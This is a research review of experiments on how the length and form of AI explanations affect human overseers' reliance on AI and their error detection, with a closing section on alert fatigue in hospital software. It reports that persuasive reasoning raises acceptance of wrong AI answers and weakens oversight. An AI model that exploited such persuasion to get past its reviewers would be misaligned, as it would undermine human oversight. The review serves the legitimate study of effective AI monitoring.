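| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants who saw reasoning gained less from the extra score, apparently because they stuck with the AI more often when they had good grounds to overrule it. This overreliance occurred even though everyone had first made their own judgment. However, the gain was smaller partly because reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy in the first phase, when agreeing with the AI was usually wise, which left less to gain in the second. The difference in gains may therefore be larger than any difference in the accuracy of final decisions.

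Extensive reasoning was three times as long as brief reasoning but raised agreement by only 0.4 points in the second phase, a difference well within chance. If more words simply made people more compliant, the group that saw extensive reasoning should have agreed clearly more often, so this counts against a simple length effect. Cutting the reasoning to a third also didn't fix the overreliance.

Another possibility is that few people read the additional arguments. The text appeared at 20 words per second, to imitate an AI thinking aloud. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) uses a model to predict reading times and reports an average of about 233 milliseconds per word for AI-written text, or just over four words per second. At that pace, the extensive version would take 42 seconds to read, but the full text was on the screen after nine seconds. It also opened with the same argument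 as the brief version, so anyone who stopped after the first paragraph had read much the same thing in either group.

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, found a similar plateau over a wider range of lengths. Participants in Japan chose between routes with an AI's recommendation. Explanations of 300 and 1,000 characters led to more acceptance than explanations of 50 characters, but acceptance didn't differ between 100, 300 and 1,000 characters. The researchers estimate that 100 Japanese characters correspond to about 50 English words, so the longest explanation was equivalent to roughly 500 words. Trust ratings didn't change with length.

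These findings are more consistent than they first appear. Steyvers and colleagues saw confidence rise between about 30 and 90 words, while the two experiments that found a plateau mostly compared texts above 50 words. Plausibly, people want to see that an answer has reasons, and a few sentences are enough to satisfy them. But the experiments differ in task, language and measure. The Japanese study also can't show whether anyone decided better, because choosing a route is a matter of taste.

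### The time that longer answers take

Researchers have measured people's speed less often and less consistently than their confidence. The clearest result comes from a study that predates chatbots. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had people check whether a recommendation followed from a list of rules, such as which foods an imaginary alien likes in which weather. The list was 2, 6 or 10 lines long.

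Each extra line of explanation added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so going from 2 lines to 10 added about half a minute. Accuracy fell only slightly. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and suspect that participants coped with harder explanations by slowing down. Participants also rated 10-line explanations about 1.4 points out of 10 lower than 2-line ones. People seem to like length less when they must work through every line, which is an exception to the idea that they find fuller output more helpful.

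In a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), greater length added around 10 seconds to the time people took, while newly defined concepts added around 20. Word count is therefore a crude guide to how long an overseer will spend on an output. The format of an explanation was also linked to the time people took in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, where 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI, but it had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

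People don't always use extra time to check more carefully. In the clinical task of *Fool Me Once?* (2024), they took 36.0 seconds per case with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combined text and visual explanation, but they spent no longer on cases where the explanation was wrong. One possible reason comes from the nurse-scheduling experiment, where eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. People seem to have read about the plan instead of checking it.

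Two newer experiments show how much the answer depends on when timing starts and who takes part. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted things such as whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was about the same in all groups. Only the extremely persuasive explanations made people clearly slower, and the three styles were similar in length, so the number of words wasn't the cause. But the timer started only once the last word of the explanation had appeared, so it missed any reading before then.

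*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added AI-written explanations to charts. Among 128 participants, the median time on a page rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier sample of 63 people who used the same materials, times rose by 80% to 158%. The paper does not explain why the results differ, and its timer also ran while people entered their ratings, so neither result is strong evidence.

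Such variation probably arises partly because some people read explanations and others skip them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants spent only a few seconds on the explanations and missed an attention test inside them, though the researchers concede that they had hidden it too well. Participants' accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion. Someone who skims spends little extra time on a longer answer and gets little extra protection from it.

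### What a shorter answer can leave out

In all the length experiments above, the AI's verdict stayed the same and only the amount of support for it changed. In real use, a short answer can also leave out something the reader needs. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured this with 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety, each with two or three critical items that a good answer must contain. Five current AI models answered them, with and without a stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers".

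Depending on the model, between 4% and 16% of answers lacked at least one critical item without the note, and between 12% and 64% did with it. In 78% to 96% of these cases, nothing in the answer told the user that anything was missing. This complicates the case for giving overseers less text, because they can't notice a missing warning, whereas they can skip a paragraph they don't need.

Short answers could still include the necessary warnings. In one test, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. The model with the worst record of omissions answered in 23 words and still included the warning about distance from the house. Cahyono used AI judges to grade the answers and didn't test what people did after reading them, so the effect of the omissions on people's decisions is unknown.

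Records of real conversations are also evidence against a rule based on word counts. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about finance and health. They found no fixed relationship between the length of the AI's responses and signs of trouble, such as users repeating a request or saying that an answer made no sense. A more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests when responses were short, but this association was weaker when they were long.

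In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students understood less after longer responses from an AI tutor and more after responses that elaborated on a point concretely. Neither study assigned response lengths at random. A tutor may well write more for a student who is already confused, so the confusion could have led to the longer responses.

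### How far the experiments are from real reports

On this evidence, length alone makes people more likely to accept an answer, though this effect seems to stop growing early. Longer answers also slow people down if they read them. No study has yet shown convincingly that length makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the best experiment on this question found no difference.

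Even the "long" texts in these experiments are shorter than many ordinary AI answers today. Friedman and colleagues' longest output had 150 words, and the extensive reasoning in the hiring task had about 180. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) had 12 language models review scientific papers, and their average review lengths ranged from 194 to 516 words, compared with 155 for human reviewers. In Cahyono's study, one model's median answer to an everyday question was 482 words before a planted preference for brevity cut it to 4. Only the Japanese study reached about 500 words, and its task had no wrong answers to catch.

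The 1,200-word incident report is eight times as long as the longest output in the error-catching experiment. At 233 milliseconds per word, the engineer would need 4 minutes and 40 seconds to read it, against 19 seconds for the 80-word version. Reading 150 words takes about 35 seconds, so participants in these experiments never had to choose between reading everything and acting in time, as an engineer with a website down must. The engineer might skim, read only the first paragraph, or trust the report because it looks thorough. People who diagnosed errors in AI reasoning for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long chains of reasoning overwhelming, and the records that AI agents leave of their work can be even longer.

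## Do AI explanations help people catch errors?

An AI can lengthen an answer by adding its reasoning, a confidence score, links to sources or arguments against its own conclusion, and these additions have different effects. In most experiments, reasoning makes people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right. Sources and quotations seem to be better at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the advantage is modest, and in the most detailed study it disappeared once people had practised.

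### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers had already determined which were accurate.

The researchers also trained an AI to check each sentence in five steps:

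1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for each claim.
3. Select relevant quotations from the search results.
4. Explain whether the quotations support each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

They ran the AI 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. For example, if the AI rated a sentence accurate in 24 of 40 remaining runs, its confidence was 60%.

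The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. People did better than that, so a human check was most useful on these sentences. The question was whether the AI could still help people with them.

The researchers divided people into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no AI help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw a "debate", in which one full AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it wasn't. Everyone could search the web. The researchers warned the groups with AI help that the AI could be misleading.

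People without help judged 67.3% of the 280 sentences correctly. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but the detailed results consistently give 67.3%.) Only the search results with evidence significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3%. This is evidence-only assistance, which gives a reviewer sources and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, neither significantly different from no help.

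The reason becomes clearer when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | +0.13 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | +0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | +0.60 |

The 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. In the last two columns, disagreeing with the AI's verdict counts as rejecting it. The first two groups never saw the verdict, so their c only reflects how often they happened to agree with it.

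The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and harmed their performance most when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, they mainly shifted the criterion, making people more willing to accept the AI's conclusions. Showing only the evidence mainly improved sensitivity. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI could find useful quotations even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

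The finding that reasoning and verdicts do harm is firmer than the finding that evidence helps. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of the nine worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result as strong as the overall benefit of evidence. Evidence alone also wasn't significantly better than most of the displays that included reasoning.

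### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with people from the same pool, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. Without help, they judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly. Showing them only the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

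This is the most direct evidence so far that exhaustive output can make overseers less accurate. The fullest display contained everything in the evidence-only version, so people who saw it could have relied on the quotations and ignored the rest, but they did worse than people who had no AI help.

However, the result applies to sentences that the researchers picked because the AI was unsure about them. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time, so its verdicts would mislead people much less often. Some of the fuller displays worked better than evidence alone when the AI was more confident. The result may therefore not apply to an overseer who sees everything an AI produces, rather than only the difficult cases.

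Every kind of AI help increased the time people spent on each sentence. Search results alone added the most time, even though they didn't improve accuracy, and evidence alone also added a lot. The researchers suggest that people were visiting and reading the linked pages. That may be what an overseer should do, but it would delay an engineer trying to fix a website that is down.

### Explanations compared with sources

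*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. The 308 participants answered factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answers alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil.

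| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations again increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

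Participants rated explanations higher than sources, even though sources led to better decisions. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification for Theta's answer almost the same when it gave an explanation for a right answer (5.52) as when it gave one for a wrong answer (5.51). They rated sources alone lower, at 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones. For right answers, they gave explanations with sources the highest ratings. The Word Scramble players similarly preferred longer advice, even though it worked no better.

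Whether explanations, sources or both help most depends on how often the AI is right. The table's figures imply that, if people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, explanations alone would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. For explanations with sources, the threshold would be about 57%. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy while making rare errors harder to catch, which is a poor tradeoff for an overseer whose job is to catch them.

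Sources are also useful only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. They took about twice as long when they clicked (2.11 minutes instead of 1.08). Participants chose whether to click, so more careful people may account for some of this difference. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make a wrong answer look trustworthy.

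Explanations did help people catch errors when they contained a contradiction, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time with these explanations and 16.7% with consistent ones. The researchers add that people might miss such contradictions in longer or more technical responses.

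### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Many AI models now reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and some let users read this reasoning trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether traces help people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian university entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems, four of which the AI had answered correctly, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

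Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument the researchers had a model write afterwards in support of the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
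| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this conclusion for the one-sided argument, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not for the full trace. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.57, against 0.54 for people who saw arguments on both sides and 0.16 for people who saw only the answer.

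With 25 people per group, even the apparent advantage of showing arguments for both sides could be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements. The similar DeepMind debate didn't improve accuracy either. It didn't help people when the AI was right or mislead them when it was wrong. It also contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers suspect that people stopped engaging with it. A short counterargument might work better than full arguments for both sides, but neither experiment tested one.

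Helpfulness ratings were misleading here too. People found the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, and the full trace helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer in 86.7% of cases. They judged the answer correctly in 55.8% of those cases, compared with 66.7% of cases where they found the trace unhelpful. One interpretation is that a confusing trace is sometimes a useful warning. If so, rewriting the trace as a pleasant summary could remove that warning.

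### Narratives that persuade

An experiment by Marusich and colleagues helps explain how people can rely on an AI more without becoming more accurate. It used predictions about students and incomes, and varied how persuasive GPT-4o's explanations were. People who saw a neutrally worded explanation with the prediction followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Their accuracy stayed about the same, although the AI was right about 70% of the time and following it more often should normally have helped. Their reliance grew at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

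People who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when the AI was wrong than those who also saw an explanation. About 30% of them did better than the AI's own predictions, compared with 31% of people given neutral explanations and 23% of those given persuasive ones. The drop to 23% was not statistically significant, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis of wrong predictions in advance, so both results are only suggestive. The extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance as much as the neutral ones did, perhaps because obvious salesmanship puts people off.

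Experienced evaluators also responded to persuasive text. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw only its verdict on whether a proposal should pass, and some also saw a written rationale. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

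In this 2025 version of the paper, evaluators screened better with either kind of AI help than with none, but adding a rationale to the verdict brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes newer results that are less favourable to explanations. Judged against an independent expert panel's decisions, evaluators did better with the verdict alone than with no help, but not with the verdict and a rationale, even though they followed the AI more often when it gave one. Evaluators who saw the rationale rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced and were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

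An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), found that this extra compliance was concentrated on subjective criteria, where evaluators followed a verdict 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Such criteria are the hardest to check against the proposal itself. Accuracy is also harder to define for them, because the expert panel's judgement is a reasonable benchmark but not an objective fact.

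*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found the same gap between confidence and accuracy. AI-written narratives about a model's predictions changed people's confidence regardless of what the narratives contained, but didn't detectably improve accuracy. A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that older kinds of explanation, such as lists of influential factors, often didn't improve people's decisions compared with showing them the AI's prediction alone.

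Still, the case against explanations is easy to overstate. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts how Cohen, Kraus and colleagues revised a paper first titled "The Persuasion Paradox". Their participants recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself and from 37.5% when it gave only a numerical estimate of its confidence. The revised paper kept these figures but reported that the differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055). It concluded instead that no single kind of support works everywhere.

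### When an explanation is worth checking

Whether an explanation helps probably depends on how hard it is to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's explanation or accept its answer. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer.

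In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal this, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI's diagnosis is wrong and an 80% chance that a check would reveal the error. If acting on a wrong diagnosis would keep the website down for another 30 minutes, checking is worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes. Reading the 1,200-word report would take almost twice that. Looking at a graph of database connections might take 20 seconds.

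Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Explanations didn't reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but they did on hard ones, because checking the AI's route was much easier than finding one. Overreliance increased when the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, and decreased when they paid people more for correct answers.

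This account also fits the cases where explanations failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage by reading either the passage or the AI's explanation. The two methods were about equally difficult, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. The exam problems in the study of reasoning traces posed a similar difficulty, because following a physics argument takes much of the knowledge needed to make one. But a verbatim quotation about vitamin C in strawberries takes seconds to compare with the claim it is supposed to support.

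Images can be even easier to check. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compared AI verdicts alone with verdicts accompanied by heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. Both groups could look at the highlighted area and use their expertise to judge whether anything was wrong.

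Expertise should generally make checking easier. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI help even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Many of the experiments on explanations recruited members of the public, so specialists may be harder to mislead than the results suggest. But the DeepMind result with practised fact-checkers suggests that experience doesn't always protect people.

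That study also raises a problem for the cost-benefit account. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Among people working alone, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, which suggests that the bonus made them try harder. But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were far less accurate on those sentences than those working alone. Lack of effort can't be the whole explanation if the AI's reasoning also misleads people who are trying.

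People may need to think for themselves before the AI's reasoning can influence them. For this reason, one of the techniques tested in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) asks people for their own judgement first. The hiring experiment suggested that shortening the reasoning may not be enough. A more promising approach is to give overseers something they can check against a source outside the AI's answer, such as a quotation, a measurement or a marked area of an image.

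### Whether people add anything to the AI

Even an explanation that improves people's decisions may not make a human check worthwhile. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they were more likely to do well where people alone were better than the AI. When the AI is better, a person who overrules it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

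This is a demanding standard. In many of these experiments, people with AI help still did better than people without it, and an overseer may be needed for reasons other than average accuracy, such as preventing rare but catastrophic errors. But an improvement over unaided people is not enough to prove that a review process works. Jain and colleagues cite a similar result for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of other AI output. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

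In another fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that confident AI predictions can also reduce the value of a human check by making people try less hard. Their participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, much like the judges who discounted advice, which can keep people from benefiting fully from the AI's accuracy.

One response is to ask people only about cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. The DeepMind researchers accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people had evidence-only assistance. However, the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, and some of the people with evidence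 had more practice than those without it.

The method also requires an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because people never see the errors it makes confidently. In the later round, with practised fact-checkers, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without AI help and 90.5% with evidence from the AI. By then, almost all of the improvement over the AI alone came from choosing which sentences people should check, rather than from the AI's help in checking them.

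## What do medical alerts show about giving too many warnings?

Hospital software warns doctors about possible dangers, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Studies of these alerts cover millions of real decisions, far more than the experiments on AI explanations. Because the studies concern the number of warnings rather than their length, they apply best to AI answers with many caveats and alternatives.

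### How alerts arise and why doctors dismiss them

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians as they work. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of rules, and shows an alert if the order breaks a rule. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, which means dismissing it without following it. Many systems also give reminders, for example that a patient is due for a flu vaccination.

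Alert rules often cover far more than the real dangers. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* that simple systems warn whenever the patient's allergy list contains the prescribed drug or a related one. These lists often include side effects that aren't allergies, and many related drugs carry little risk. More complex systems consider context, such as whether the patient has already taken the drug safely, which is a reason doctors often give for overriding allergy alerts.

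Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* mentions research indicating that makers of health-record software set alerts to appear too often in order to avoid liability. AI developers may have a similar reason to add caveats.

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Two later studies found rates near the top of that range. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found an override rate of 95% at two Saudi hospitals, with 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

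The review's full text appears in van der Sijs's 2009 thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Doctors said they overrode alerts mainly because too many were minor, irrelevant or repeated. Some also found alerts too long and hard to interpret. In one survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug-interaction alerts without checking them. However, doctors at one hospital overrode 90% of all alerts but only 27% of the serious overdose warnings.

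### When dismissing an alert is the right decision

Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The remaining overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. In a larger Boston study, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, clinicians overrode 52% of 157,000 alerts, and 53% of those overrides were appropriate.

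Researchers disagree about how worrying high override rates are. In *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, Sittig, Krall and colleagues (2006) argue that nearly all the alerts in several studies with high override rates were valid, so ignoring them went against best practice. But in one study covered by the 2006 review, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts.

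Part of the disagreement is about what makes an alert valid. An alert that a patient is taking two interacting drugs can be correct but useless if the doctor already knows this and is monitoring the patient. Caveats in an AI's answer can likewise be true without affecting the decision.

Researchers therefore can't conclude from a high override rate that doctors are careless, or from a fall in the rate that their decisions have improved. To know whether extra alerts do harm, researchers have to find out whether doctors start missing important ones.

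### Why most alarms are false

When a danger is rare, even accurate warning software usually gives more false alerts than real ones. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software detects 95% of dangerous prescriptions but also flags 5% of safe ones. For every 1,000 prescriptions, it gives 0.95 real alerts on average and about 50 false ones, so only about one alert in 54 is real.

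In general, if b is the base rate, H the share of dangers that the software detects and F the share of safe cases that set it off, then

share of alerts that are real = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

Reducing false alarms would make each alert more likely to be real, while better detection would hardly help here. If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, about one alert in 12 would be real. If the software instead caught every dangerous prescription, one in 51 would be.

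A doctor who overrode every alert from the original system would be right 98% of the time but miss every real danger it flagged. Few people go that far, but false alarms do make them respond less. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) summarises research from other fields in which people learned, consciously or not, that an alarm was unreliable. False alarms could also make people worse at the task the alarm interrupted.

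Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may match their response rate to the share of alarms that are real. If someone who couldn't tell real alarms from false ones responded to one alert in 54, they would catch only about 2% of the dangers that the software had detected.

Broader warnings can therefore make a system less safe. Suppose a hospital widens its rules so that the software detects 95% of dangers instead of 80%, but false alarms rise from 1% to 5%. The share of real alerts falls from about one in 13 to one in 54. If this reduces doctors' chance of acting on a real alert from 60% to 40%, they will prevent 38% of dangers instead of 48%. The wider rules help only if doctors remain at least 84% as likely to act on a real alert as before (80 divided by 95). The same tradeoff applies to an AI that mentions every remote possibility and to an AI agent that asks for approval before every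 harmless step.

### Overload and desensitization

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to warnings as they receive more of them, especially uninformative ones. Ancker and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. One is overload, when clinicians have too little time or attention to separate useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitization, when they respond less and less to an alert simply because they have seen it so often. Hospitals should remove uninformative alerts if the cause is overload, but might retire old alerts or make them look new if it is desensitization.

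To test these explanations, the researchers analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. More than a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The researchers treated these repeats as a sign of uninformative alerts because they couldn't check over a million alerts by hand.

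The table compares clinicians above and below the median on three measures.

| Measure | Reminders accepted by clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per patient visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patient visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |

After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits per year made no significant difference.

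The 30% is a relative fall, so an acceptance rate of 20% would become 14% with one more reminder and 9.8% with two. If extra reminders caused this fall, adding them could reduce the total number that clinicians act on. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders per visit acts on 0.60 on average. This would drop to 0.56 with four reminders and 0.49 with five. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2.

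This study was observational, however, and there are other explanations. Clinicians who receive more reminders may have sicker patients with more urgent problems, which the number of illnesses per patient only partly measures. The result for repeats is even harder to interpret. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats, but someone with a good reason to decline a reminder will probably decline it again, which lowers their acceptance rate without any fatigue. Declining reminders may also create repeats, if the software keeps showing a reminder until someone acts on it.

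Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect the cause was an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they took. Drug alerts were little use for testing either explanation, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

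Being busy may still matter. Sittig and colleagues surveyed primary care physicians at a health organisation in the northwestern United States, and 80% of the 110 who replied said they were less likely to accept alerts when they were behind schedule. The number of visits in a year is a poor measure of whether a clinician was running late when a particular alert appeared. The engineer whose website is down is more like a physician running late than one who sees many patients a year.

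### Does response fall over time?

Ancker and colleagues found no general sign of desensitization. If desensitization lowered acceptance, acceptance should start high when an alert is new and then decline. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination in older patients followed that pattern, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, and clinicians who already saw thousands of alerts a year may have been tired of new ones from the start.

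Other studies did find a decline. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians who received alerts about patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. The physicians' response rate started at about 50% and was still about 35% after 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues give the fall as 2.7% per week, but Health Data Management's *Study* gives it as 2.7% per two weeks, which fits the results better. A relative fall of 2.7% every two weeks would reduce 50% to about 31% over 36 weeks, while the same fall every week would reduce it to 19%.

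Over the same period, the share of alerts that led physicians to refer a patient to the trial fell from 33% to 9%. Physicians may have become less interested, or they may already have referred the most suitable patients, which would not be fatigue.

A longer study, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul for 18 months. Doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts, which appeared beneath the prescription as they typed and did not interrupt them. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and it averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. It rose more among doctors who received more alerts. But the number of alerts also increased after the first year, so either desensitization or overload could explain the rise.

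These studies suggest that people can slowly lose interest in an alert. An overseer who starts well with a new AI system may be less responsive a year later, and an hour-long test would not detect this.

### Is it the number of alerts or their quality?

The 2006 review found no relationship between the number of alerts at a hospital and its override rate, though it had few studies to compare. The number of alerts may not be all that matters, because hospitals also differ in how useful their alerts are. A hospital with many good alerts might have a lower override rate than one with a few bad ones.

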